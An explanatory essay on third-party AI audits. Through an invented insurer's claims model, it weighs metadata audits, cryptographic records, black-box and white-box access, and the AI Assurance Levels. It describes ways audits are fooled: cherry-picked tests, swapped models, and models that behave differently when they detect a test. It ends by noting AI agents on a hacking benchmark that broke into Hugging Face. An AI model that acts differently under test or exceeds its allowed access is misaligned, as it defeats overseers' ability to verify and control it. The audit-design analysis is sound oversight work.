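# Verifiability and trust in third-party AI audits: what an auditor who never saw the model can establish

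## What does an AI audit promise, and to whom?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, that ends in a report on whether particular statements about the system are true or whether the system meets particular criteria. The practice takes much of its vocabulary from accounting, where outside auditors examine a company's books on behalf of investors who cannot do so themselves. Governments have started to require something similar for software that makes decisions about people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists rules in the European Union, Canada, California and New York City that require audits or similar assessments of automated or data-driven systems.

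Some auditors test the model themselves. Others conduct metadata audits, in which they examine only records about the model, such as version numbers, test scores, descriptions of data, settings and logs. Critics object that a metadata auditor has to trust whoever wrote the records. Defenders answer that cryptography can make the records checkable.

In an invented case, a health insurer uses a model to approve or refuse claims. A hospital group treats the insurer's customers and bills the insurer, so a wrong refusal leaves the group with an unpaid bill or a patient in debt. Before it renews its contract, the group wants assurance that the model errs on at most 5% of claims, where an error is a decision that the policy's terms do not support. The insurer has tested the model and recorded an error rate of 4%. Nobody at the hospital group has seen the model or watched the test.

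### Company, auditor, relying party

The hospital group can't simply trust the 4% figure, because the insurer has a stake in it. The insurer keeps the money when its model wrongly refuses a claim, and it wants the contract. Its staff may have measured honestly, but an outsider can't tell whether they did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the general problem. A company can draw on inside access when it makes statements about itself, but those statements lack the credibility of ones from someone with no conflict of interest, and outsiders without a conflict often lack the access they would need. The paper covers companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, not those that only deploy them, but the same problem applies to an insurer.

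Such claims are also easy to make. A rival insurer whose model errs on 9% of insurance claims, or who never tested its model, can print "4%" in its brochure. Brundage and colleagues expect this to distort the market, because careful developers spend money on care while careless ones make similar claims for less. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful developer gains no advantage from the extra spending.

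Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, which a relying party gets from a third party rather than from the claimant. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, which here is the hospital group and elsewhere may be a regulator, an investor or the public. *Three party relationship*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls the company the "responsible party", the auditor the "practitioner" and the relying parties the "users". According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, an engagement meets the international framework for assurance only if the report has at least one intended user besides the responsible party. A report that the insurer commissions for its own managers would therefore not qualify, however thorough the work.

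Either side or both may hire the auditor, and ICAEW asks the auditor to demonstrate independence in every case. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the company does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, and call a hired outsider "external". Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for independent outsiders, including those the company pays. This wider sense suits the insurer's case, since the insurer may well pay the auditor.

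What the auditor should examine also depends on who will rely on the report. When a company plans to publish the report and its readers are unknown, ICAEW advises auditors to accept the work only if they can identify a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the criteria are suitable. An overall error rate might satisfy the hospital group's finance director, but a patient with a rare disease would learn very little from it, since a model could refuse every claim for that disease and still err on 4% of claims overall.

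### Checking a claim and judging against a standard

Audits can verify claims or evaluate systems and organisations. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. The audits they propose include evaluation against relevant standards. Cen and Alur describe examples of both in American car regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency's audits verify the fuel economy figures that manufacturers must disclose, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's audits evaluate cars against federal standards, whatever the manufacturer may have claimed about them.

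In the insurer's case, verification means checking whether 4% is the true figure. Evaluation means judging whether the model, or the way the insurer tests and supervises it, is good enough by some outside measure, such as the hospital group's 5%. An auditor can fully verify the figure without doing any evaluation. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme case of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release, which an auditor could verify without much benefit to anyone.

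The claim must also be stated precisely before anyone verifies it. A metadata auditor can quickly check that the insurer's file contains the figure 4%. It is harder to establish that a properly run test produced that figure, and harder still to establish that the model errs on 4% of the insurance claims it decides today. The hospital group cares about the last of these, but a report labeled "verified" could be about any of them.

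### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also differ in how sure they undertake to be. Accountants recognise two levels, reasonable and limited assurance, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) explains in its *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) for audits of companies' sustainability reports. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion that the information is fairly presented. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, accepts a greater risk, and gives a negative conclusion that nothing has come to their attention to make them believe the information is materially wrong.

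IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) explains that a full audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, while a review of them gives limited assurance. For subjects other than historical financial information and sustainability, accountants still use an older standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), which would presumably cover an insurer's error rate.

According to the IAASB, even reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels, falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The board does not define either level as a probability, and leaves what counts as acceptable or meaningful to professional judgement. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above the point where it clearly adds to a reader's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues start from the same two terms in their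 four-step scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels.

The negative form, "nothing has come to our attention," deserves suspicion when the auditor has seen little. In a limited engagement, an auditor whose procedures turn up nothing troubling may stop. If the only procedure is to read the insurer's record, and the record is tidy, that sentence will be true whether the model errs on 4% of claims or on 20%. Its value depends on whether the auditor looked where a false figure would have shown.

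IAASB guards against such credulity by requiring professional scepticism, under which an auditor may not accept a plausible statement at face value unless it is consistent with other evidence. The guide gives the example of a producer of tinned and dry foods whose emissions and waste had fallen. Management says a lockdown cut production. A member of the audit team, thinking that people buy more tinned food in a lockdown, checks the sales records and finds that sales rose. An auditor can therefore catch a bad explanation from records alone, provided there are several kinds of records and the company did not shape them all to fit the same story. In the insurer's case, an auditor might compare the 4% with the number of refusals the insurer reversed on appeal, or with the hospital group's files of disputed bills.

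### How much the auditor gets to see

Access comes in degrees. The rungs below run roughly from least to most.

| Access | What the auditor has | The insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Records about the model | The version number, the date of the test, a description of the test claims, the figure of 4% |
| Output data from the company | Decisions the model has already made, in a file that the company hands over | Last year's claims, with the model's decision on each |
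| Black-box access | The ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs | The auditor submits claims of its own choosing and counts the errors |
| White-box access | The same, plus the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour) and internal workings | The auditor also examines what the model computes on the way to a refusal |
| Staff and internal documents | Interviews, minutes, emails, incident reports | The auditor asks claims managers which version is running and who can overrule it |

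New York City has put the second rung into practice. Under its Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur examine, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require the auditor to use historical data from the tool's actual use, and allow test data only when there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result. An auditor can therefore compute the required selection rates for each sex and ethnic group without querying the tool. The rules also allow some historical data, such as particular time periods, to be excluded if the public summary discloses the choice. An insurer with the same freedom could leave out a bad quarter, and the auditor would still calculate a correct rate for the remaining quarters.

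With black-box access, the auditor chooses the questions. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Various forms of "grey-box" access lie between the two. For instance, the auditor may see the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading general-purpose models had only the access of an ordinary user, and anything beyond black-box access was rare.

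Staff and documents are at the top of the table because companies guard them closely and because an auditor can learn things from them that no test of the model would reveal. Cen and Alur concede that black-box testing cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But access to staff and documents does not include the levels of access below it. An auditor could interview half the insurer's staff and read years of minutes without ever running a claim through the model.

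### Why companies refuse the upper rungs

An auditor who can see how a company trained its model learns trade secrets that Cen and Alur consider probably the company's most valuable intellectual property. The law often protects those secrets. California's privacy statute, for example, does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets in its risk assessments. Confidentiality agreements offer only limited protection. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, by OpenMined, a group that builds software for remote audits, points out that a company can hardly enforce limits on what someone does with information after sharing it.

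Theft is a separate worry, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two leading developers. Each additional person with access increases the risk. The insurer has another reason to limit access, since anyone who learned exactly how the model decides could write fraudulent claims that pass.

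Privacy law also restricts who may read the insurer's test claims, because they are medical histories. Cen and Alur note that the European Union's data protection regulation lets even regulators handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

These are good reasons, but a company with a bad model can give them just as easily. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. When a refusal is justified, the usual compromise is to give the auditor restricted access, but the restrictions can defeat the purpose of having access. For example, some companies run the auditor's queries on the auditor's behalf, which limits the auditor's ability to produce and verify its own results, as OpenMined observes. In the table's terms, such an auditor no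 longer has black-box access, only output data from the company.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Defenders of metadata audits propose to get round the refusal with cryptography, and three of their tools are simple enough to define at once.

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Anyone who has the file can compute it, and it changes if the file changes. If the insurer publishes the hash of its test record in March, and the auditor computes the same hash from the copy it receives in June, nobody altered the 4% figure in between.

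A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden content, so its owner cannot later swap the content without detection. The insurer could commit to its model's weights on the day of the test without showing them to anybody. If a court later ordered it to produce those weights, no other file would match the published value.

A digital signature is a code showing that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. With the insurer's signature on the record, the hospital group can prove to others that the 4% figure came from the insurer (or from someone who had obtained its key).

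All three work equally well on a false record. If the test had come out at 9% and an employee had typed 4%, the hash would still match and the signature would still be valid.

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It can also run a test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip designed to stop the company from tampering with the test. So the insurer may be able to offer more than a bare figure, even though it refused to open its model. Can an auditor who sees only the insurer's record, or a proof about it, give the hospital group good reason to believe that the model errs on no more than 5% of claims?

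## Why must an auditor who never saw the model trust its metadata?

Suppose the insurer, having refused to open its model, hires a metadata auditor, which may be a firm of people or a software platform with a small staff. The auditor collects records about the model and matches each one to a control, which is a requirement in a law or standard, such as testing a model for accuracy before release. It then applies a rule that marks each control as passed or failed, adds up the marks, and issues a score or certificate, which the insurer forwards to the hospital group.

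An auditor can receive records through forms, uploaded documents or a read-only connection to the company's systems. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of forms for the European Union's AI Act. The company fills in one card about its whole project, and the suppliers of its datasets and component models fill in cards about theirs. Each card is a list of attributes with simple values, often true or false. The company and its suppliers can provide these values by answering a questionnaire, having code write them, or having a language model extract them from documents. A program then applies if-then rules to all the cards to predict whether the project complies with the Act, using only the information the parties entered.

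### A worked design: AI Trust OS

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that relies mainly on read-only connections, and sets out four principles. The platform should discover AI systems by observation, without waiting for staff to declare them. Machines should collect the evidence. Checks should run continuously instead of once a year. Trust should rest on how the company has built its systems, not on its policy documents.

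Probes are short programs that each check one connected service. A probe decrypts the company's credential, makes a fixed set of read-only requests, turns the answers into "pass", "fail" or "untested", stores the result with the time, and wipes the credential from memory. The platform applies that result to every standard that requires the same control, so one check can count towards SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a company's security and related controls), ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and the AI Act. A language model writes the final documents. It is instructed to act as "an elite compliance auditor" and to use only the "verified evidence" it receives, which is a list of passed checks.

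Probes may read configuration metadata, such as whether logging is on or which models are active, but no source code or prompt content. The paper calls this boundary "zero-trust", a network security term for giving no user or program access by default. It protects the insurer from the platform, because a break-in at the platform would expose little. It does not reduce the hospital group's need to trust the insurer, and it prevents the probes from detecting how a model answered any question. The design includes a module that attacks models with hostile inputs, which would go beyond metadata, but the evaluation reports no results from it.

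Bandara and colleagues ran that evaluation once, on 6 April 2026, on the accounts of a financial firm they name Acme Financial Services. They describe the firm's workspace as representative, and the stock name suggests a demonstration rather than a real customer. Eight connections produced a score of 61 out of 100 and fifteen findings, four of them critical, including a storage folder open to the public. Two of the eight checks passed outright.

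The platform's best result was finding a model that nobody had declared. A probe of Amazon's model-hosting service listed four active models, including a custom classifier in production that was missing from Acme's own register and had no named owner or documented training data. A form would probably have missed it. This one find does not show how reliably the platform detects such models, because the authors had no independent count of what the probes missed. They also concede that testing a single workspace limits how far the results generalise. The platform could not establish whether the classifier was accurate, because none of the eight probes tested whether any model's answers were right.

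Some details of the run are less reassuring. One probe searched 2,847 logged model runs and found 112 full names and 43 email addresses that Acme should have removed. The probe could hardly have found these without reading the logs, which seems to conflict with the rule about content. Each stored result has a hash, but the platform computes it from only the record's identifier, its status and the workspace's identifier, so someone could change the date or the list of findings and the hash would still match.

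### Six links from the model to the certificate

The objection to metadata audits is easiest to see if one lays out everything that has to hold between the model and the certificate.

| Link | The insurer's case | Can the platform examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use | The model that decides claims today | No |
| The test that was run | Staff put a set of test claims through a model | No |
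| The result | The number of decisions that were wrong | No |
| The record of the result | "4%" in a file, with a version number and a date | Yes |
| The platform's rule | Pass if the recorded error rate is at most 5% and the test is less than a year old | Yes |
| The certificate | "Accuracy: passed" | Yes |

The platform can confirm that the record satisfies the rule and that the certificate follows from the record. To apply the certificate to the model in use, the hospital group has to assume that the record matches the result, that the test was sound, and that the insurer tested the same model it now runs. The platform's only evidence for these assumptions is the record itself and whatever other records the insurer lets it read. The auditor therefore has to trust the metadata, and some critics treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it lets the auditor submit its own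 claims and produce the result itself.

Even the links that the platform can examine may be weak. The platform counted the unredacted names in Acme's log as a failure under Article 14 of the AI Act, which Bandara and colleagues describe as the article on human oversight. But personal data in a log has little to do with whether a person can overrule the model. This kind of error can at least be corrected, because the platform wrote the rule and anyone who reads the rule can dispute it.

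### How a bad record passes

The simplest failure is a false record, such as 4% entered where the true figure is 9%. This can happen without anyone lying, because a faulty test script that counts unfinished decisions as correct would produce the same file.

An accurate record may also describe a different model from the one in use. For example, the insurer might test version 3.1 in March and switch to 3.2 in April. Or it might send claims to a supplier's model under a name that always points to the newest version, and the supplier might replace the model without telling anyone. In the Acme run, the platform flagged one such name, "gpt-4o-latest", because it didn't specify a version. A rule can catch a name like this, but not a company that writes "3.1" while running 3.2.

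Records also go out of date when the model stays the same. In July the insurer starts to cover a new class of drugs, and the model, which has never processed such claims, rejects most of them. *AI Trust OS* makes each stored check expire after 90 days, but the test result being checked can be older. A probe could confirm every morning that the March result is still in its folder without anyone retesting the model.

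The hardest failure to detect is the omission of bad results. Suppose the model's true error rate is 6%, over the hospital group's limit, and the insurer tests it on 200 randomly chosen claims. The chance that a single test shows an error rate of 4% or less (eight errors or fewer) is about 15%. If the insurer draws ten separate samples, the chance of at least one such result is about 80%. The insurer files that result and deletes the other nine, so the file is incomplete even though every entry in it is true.

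A platform's design can also leave failures unreported. *AI Trust OS* includes a public page that summarizes for buyers the checks a company passed. A buyer who looked up Acme there would see a summary of its passes, even though half of its checks had failed.

A certificate should change the hospital group's mind about an insurer only to the extent that an insurer with a bad model has trouble producing a passing record. Suppose 70 of every 100 insurers that apply have models within the 5% limit, and all 70 pass. If the other 30 also pass, 70% of certified insurers are within the limit, the same share as among all applicants. If only six of the 30 pass, the figure rises to 92%.

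### A case from 2026

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of giving its clients fake security certificates. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, the company denied supplying "Potemkin audits", which create an appearance of compliance without verifying anything. Its chief executive said the accuser was an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences, taken internal data and run a smear campaign. He also apologised to customers, saying Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard, and offered them free re-audits and a new network of auditors. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator parted ways with the company. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations were unproven.

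The certificates concerned security, not the accuracy of AI models, but the same parties would handle a metadata audit of a model. Even if every accusation against Delve is false, its defence reveals a weakness in dividing the work between firms. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the company's reply that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. One firm commonly gathers the evidence and another signs, but the signer may assume that the gatherer checked the records, while the gatherer assumes that checking is the signer's job. The hospital group could not tell from a certificate which firm, if either, had checked the records.

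Uniform results across many audits give outsiders one clue. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that a finding of "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should make readers curious. A perfect pass rate should too. If a platform has never failed an applicant, readers can't use its certificate to tell good insurers from bad ones, unless bad ones never apply.

### Replies that need no cryptography

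Collecting records with software that reads settings directly leaves less room for wishful answers than a questionnaire does. The Acme run supports this, since few companies would volunteer that a storage folder was open to the public. But a probe reads only what the company has connected and what the company's systems have written. *AI Trust OS* collects a flag for whether a system has evaluations configured, and that flag can be on while the model fails every evaluation. Similarly, if the insurer's staff enter 4% in a database, a probe that fetches the figure is still relying on what they typed.

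The same limit applies to discovery. Bandara and colleagues claim that their approach eliminates unknown AI systems, but they also describe developers who call outside models through personal accounts. A model used that way without logging would leave nothing for the probes to find.

Records from a cloud provider are better evidence, because the provider has no stake in the insurer's contract. Amazon's list of active models exposed the undeclared classifier at Acme. In the insurer's case, a provider's records could show when the insurer last replaced the model file, which would expose a switch from 3.1 to 3.2 even though the platform can't examine the model itself. Coverage can still be incomplete, because the insurer chooses which accounts to connect and could run the model on its own machines. The Acme probe covered only one of Amazon's geographical regions. The provider must also have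 written the record, not just stored it, since a spreadsheet that the insurer typed and saved on Amazon's servers is no more independent than one it kept itself.

Contradictions between sources can expose false records, as they did for the IAASB's auditor of tinned food. They can also expose omissions, which few other checks can. If the insurer reports one test of 200 claims but the provider's usage log shows ten bursts of 200 in the days before, the auditor should ask about the other nine. Cross-checking works best against careless errors and clumsy fraud. When one team produces all the sources, they may all contain the same mistake, and an auditor can't cross-check a figure that appears in only one record.

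A company that signs a false statement also risks losing its contract, and perhaps a fine or a lawsuit. The deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. If a false 4% would bring the insurer $2 million and exposure would cost it $10 million, lying is profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. A metadata audit that can't detect the lie does little to raise that chance. Disputed bills, appeals and former employees probably do more. Penalties also have no effect on honest mistakes, and an insurer that filed the best of ten tests could argue that it never made a false statement. The Mondaq article reports a view among observers that liability for flawed certificates may end up with the organisations that relied on them, which would penalise the wrong party.

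A more practical argument is that shallow audits of every model may do more good than deep audits of very few. Marino and colleagues cite an official European estimate that reviewing the documentation for one AI system used as a safety component of a product takes one to two and a half days and costs €3,000 to €7,500. By comparison, the slowest probe at Acme took 2.1 seconds. An insurer with forty models might get a deep audit of one each year, whereas a platform could check all forty every day and find that eleven have no test on file. If most failures are lapses like a missing test, checking every model will catch more of them.

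But reading the false 4% every day for a year gives the hospital group no more reason to believe it than reading it once. Cheap checks are more useful for deciding which models need an expensive examination, and they do harm if buyers skip that examination because of a good score.

The last reply is the strongest within its limits, because some claims are about record-keeping itself. If the insurer claims that every model in its register has a named owner and a dated test report, an auditor can check the claim by reading the records. Configuration is similar, since a folder's settings determine whether it is open to the public. ISO 42001 calls for inventories and documented risk assessments, which suit this sort of audit. Reading the register can't show that it is complete, though, because that depends on systems outside it, as Acme's classifier showed. The reply also doesn't apply to the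 hospital group's question about a 5% error rate, which isn't about record-keeping.

### Grading metadata by who produced it

These replies apply much more strongly to some records than to others, so an auditor should grade each record separately. A sensible way to grade a record is to ask what the company would have to do to falsify it. The table is ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

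| Who produced the record | Example | What falsifying it would take | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff, by hand | "4%" typed into a form | Typing another number | Almost everything |
| The company's own software | A log written by the test program | Editing the program or the log, or keeping only the best run | Whether the test was sound and the log complete |
| A supplier | A card describing the test claims | Finding a supplier willing to exaggerate, which may be easy because suppliers want the sale | How the company used what it bought |
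| A cloud provider | The date on which the model file last changed | Deceiving the provider, or using an account that the platform doesn't know about | Whether the model's decisions are right |
| A party with opposing interests | The hospital group's file of disputed bills | Tampering with somebody else's records | Wrong refusals that nobody disputed |
| An independent tester with access | A report on claims that the tester chose and submitted | Misleading or corrupting the tester | Anything that changed after the test |

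The order is only approximate. The hospital group's file is better evidence of wrong refusals than the cloud provider's log, but it is useless for finding out which version was running. An auditor who relies on an independent tester's record is in effect passing on the audit of someone who had access. Signatures and tamper-evident logs can help the auditor grade records, because they can help establish who entered a record and when.

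One certificate usually mixes several grades of evidence. The insurer's version number might come from its cloud provider, its description of the test claims from a supplier, and its error rate from an employee. Averaging the grades into a score of 85 would hide the weak evidence for the error rate, which the hospital group's decision depends on. The platform could instead print the source beside each result: "Version: confirmed by cloud provider. Error rate: stated by the insurer, not tested." The hospital group would then know which figure to ask about before renewing the contract.

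## What does an auditor with access to the model learn?

Suppose the insurer now gives the auditor an account through which it can submit claims to the model and read the decisions. Instead of relying on the insurer's record of a 4% error rate, the auditor can assemble its own audit dataset (the test cases on which it measures the model), submit those claims and count the wrong decisions. Unlike a metadata auditor, it doesn't have to trust that the insurer ran a sound test and recorded the true result. It still has to assume that the model behind the account is the one that decides customers' claims.

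### Why some auditors want black-box access at least

Cen and Alur compare four things a company could let an auditor examine: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and the way its parts connect, without the weights), and the trained model itself.

An auditor can find problems in a model's training data, training procedure or skeleton. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This amplified emotional posts, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it.

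But an auditor who has studied all of this still doesn't know how the finished model behaves. The same data can produce many different models, depending on the learning method, settings and starting weights, and their accuracy may differ widely. An insurer could train on ten years of carefully corrected claims and still get a model that errs on 9% of them. Querying the trained model produces evidence about that particular model, which is Cen and Alur's main reason for making black-box access the minimum.

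Queries also don't expose the model's inner workings, and the same test works on any model that takes in claims and returns decisions, so the auditor can repeat it after the insurer retrains. The auditor can also test cases that haven't come up yet. In March it could submit claims for the drugs that the insurer will start to cover in July. It could also submit fifty claims for the rare disease, where an overall error rate would hide mistakes.

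Cen and Alur add that black-box tests suit AI better than they suit people, because staff who know about an audit can misreport how they would decide, whereas a model's results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong, because the insurer could connect the auditor's account to a more generous version of the model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

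### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the tester starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. The tester also sets a threshold for the evidence, which determines how often the test will fail a good model or pass a bad one. The amount of evidence the audit needs can then be worked out statistically.

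In the insurer's case, suppose the auditor submits 400 randomly chosen claims to test the null hypothesis that the model errs on at most 5% of claims. To keep the risk of failing a model that meets the limit at no more than 5%, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis only if it finds at least 28 errors, a rate of 7%. A model with a true error rate of 6%, which is over the hospital group's limit, will make that many errors only about 23% of the time, so about 77% of audits would not detect that it exceeds the limit.

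The hospital group would probably prefer the opposite null hypothesis, that the model errs on more than 5% of claims, so that the insurer has to prove otherwise. With the same 400 claims and the same 5% risk of a wrong rejection, the insurer then passes only if the auditor finds 12 errors or fewer. An honest insurer with a true rate of 4% manages this about 19% of the time. If the auditor finds 16 errors, the 4% rate that the insurer claimed, the insurer passes only if the auditor presumes that it meets the limit. A report that gives only the 4% omits the presumption that determined the result.

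With a larger sample of about 2,700 claims, an insurer at 4% would have an 80% chance of proving that it is under 5%. But someone has to read each claim against the policy to establish the right decision, which would take 675 hours at fifteen minutes a claim. Querying the model takes almost no effort by comparison.

An auditor can invent claims for a rare disease, but it can't invent a random sample of the claims the insurer receives. If the insurer picks the sample, the auditor is trusting the insurer again. The hospital group could avoid this by giving the auditor its own past bills, which would show how the model treats the group's patients but not anyone else's.

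### What queries miss

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs to do more than query the model. According to the summary of their argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), auditors who can only query the model can try a limited number of inputs, and their own biases affect which ones they write. They may also misidentify the causes of what they observe, largely because they know too little about the model's design.

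Say the auditor notices that the insurer's model refuses patients over 70 twice as often as younger ones. It might conclude that the model penalises age. The real cause could be a billing code for home nursing, which appears more often in older patients' claims. The auditor can check by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in that code, but it has to think of the code first. With the weights, it can calculate how strongly each part of a claim pushes the decision towards refusal, and the code might stand out even if nobody suspected it. (Such calculations can mislead as well, so the auditor would still want to run the pairs.)

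Casper and colleagues therefore call for white-box access and for information from outside the model, such as how the company trained it and what filters it placed around it. In the insurer's case, the filters might include a rule that sends any claim above $50,000 to a human. An auditor who didn't know about the rule could credit the model with careful decisions that a person had made.

Even grey-box access helps. For Hurel and colleagues, it includes the probabilities behind each output, fuller documentation and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on data the auditor chooses). If the model approves one claim with 99% probability and another with 51%, a black-box auditor sees only two approvals, while a grey-box auditor sees that the second was nearly rejected and can write similar claims to test.

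The two 2024 papers disagree less than Casper and colleagues' title suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, but they doubt that auditors often need the entire training pipeline, because an audit procedure that has to work on many systems cannot be tailored to each one. The access an auditor needs depends largely on the claim being tested. An auditor can measure an error rate with queries and a good sample. If the insurer claims that its model never considers whether a patient has appealed before, queries can refute the claim by finding a counterexample, but they can hardly prove it.

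### The four AI Assurance Levels

Casper also co-wrote, with Brundage and many others, the AI Assurance Levels, a scale whose lowest level is a short audit based mainly on queries. The auditor assumes less at each higher level.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors still assume | What they can catch | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
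| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed systems, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties, tampered monitoring or hardware |
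| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques unknown even to well-funded experts |

At AAL-1 the auditor can run its own claims through the insurer's model, so a false 4% in the file no longer matters much. For almost everything else it relies on the insurer's word. Brundage and colleagues call this access black-box, but it includes the model's output probabilities and its written reasoning, which others would class as grey-box. They count METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. (METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.)

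An AAL-2 auditor re-runs a sample of the company's own tests. This would probably expose the insurer that tested its model ten times and filed the best result, because the filed figure would be hard to reproduce. Re-running tests would not reliably expose an insurer that secretly used a second, harsher model for expensive claims. An AAL-3 auditor might catch that from the computing records, for example if they show only enough usage of the audited model to account for 8,000 of the 10,000 claims the insurer decided last month.

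Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they marked both dates as uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the levels they can offer now, auditors therefore have to assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. This assumption is awkward for the hospital group, which wants an audit partly because the insurer might be deceptive.

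Cost is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and the two upper levels several million a year, but stress that these are loose guesses. An insurer with one claims model would presumably pay less than a frontier developer, but it would have less to spend.

Auditors with full access would still need cryptography, because no team of inspectors can watch every machine in a data centre. At AAL-3 they would use cryptographic records of how the company trained its models, and at AAL-4 they would use tamper-evident logs and signed statements from the chips. The most intrusive audits on the scale would depend on some of the same tools that defenders of metadata audits propose.

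### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

An auditor can have good access to what it examines and still mislead the people who rely on its report, because it examined only part of what matters. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and taking it to represent the rest. The insurer might run its main model on most claims, a cheaper one on dental claims, and a customised version for one large employer. If the auditor tests only the main model and finds a 4% error rate, the finding is correct for that model, but a dentist in the hospital group should not rely on it because a different model handles dental claims.

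Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same and the system around it changes. The insurer's model might look up policy terms in a database, follow standing instructions, and pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. In June a manager changes the instructions so that the system refuses whenever a document is missing, instead of asking for it. The weights have not changed, so a hash of the model file still matches the one from March, but the error rate has gone up. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason for monitoring a system continuously.

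A system can fail even when each of its parts works. Suppose the insurer's scanning software reads only the first ten pages of a file, which is enough for almost all claims, and the model correctly refuses any claim without a surgeon's letter. Both do well when tested separately, but together they refuse claims from patients with long, complicated histories, whose letters tend to come after page ten. An auditor would find this only by submitting complete files through the same channel that customers use.

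Companies can also protect a product better than the model behind it. The insurer's claims website may have strong passwords and limits on use, while a contractor keeps a copy of the model on a shared drive. An auditor who tests only the website would report good security, but anyone who copies the file can privately test fraudulent claims on it until one passes. Brundage and colleagues call this a boundary mismatch.

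According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 auditor can rule out only some of these errors. An AAL-2 auditor also checks that the model under audit is the one in use. It can do this with statistical signatures, patterns in a model's answers that help to identify it. The insurer's auditor could run a crude version of this check by sending the same 400 claims through its own account and through the ordinary customer channel. If 50 decisions differed, and the model normally gives the same answer twice, the auditor would know that it had not been testing what customers get.

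### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found and what they could not check.

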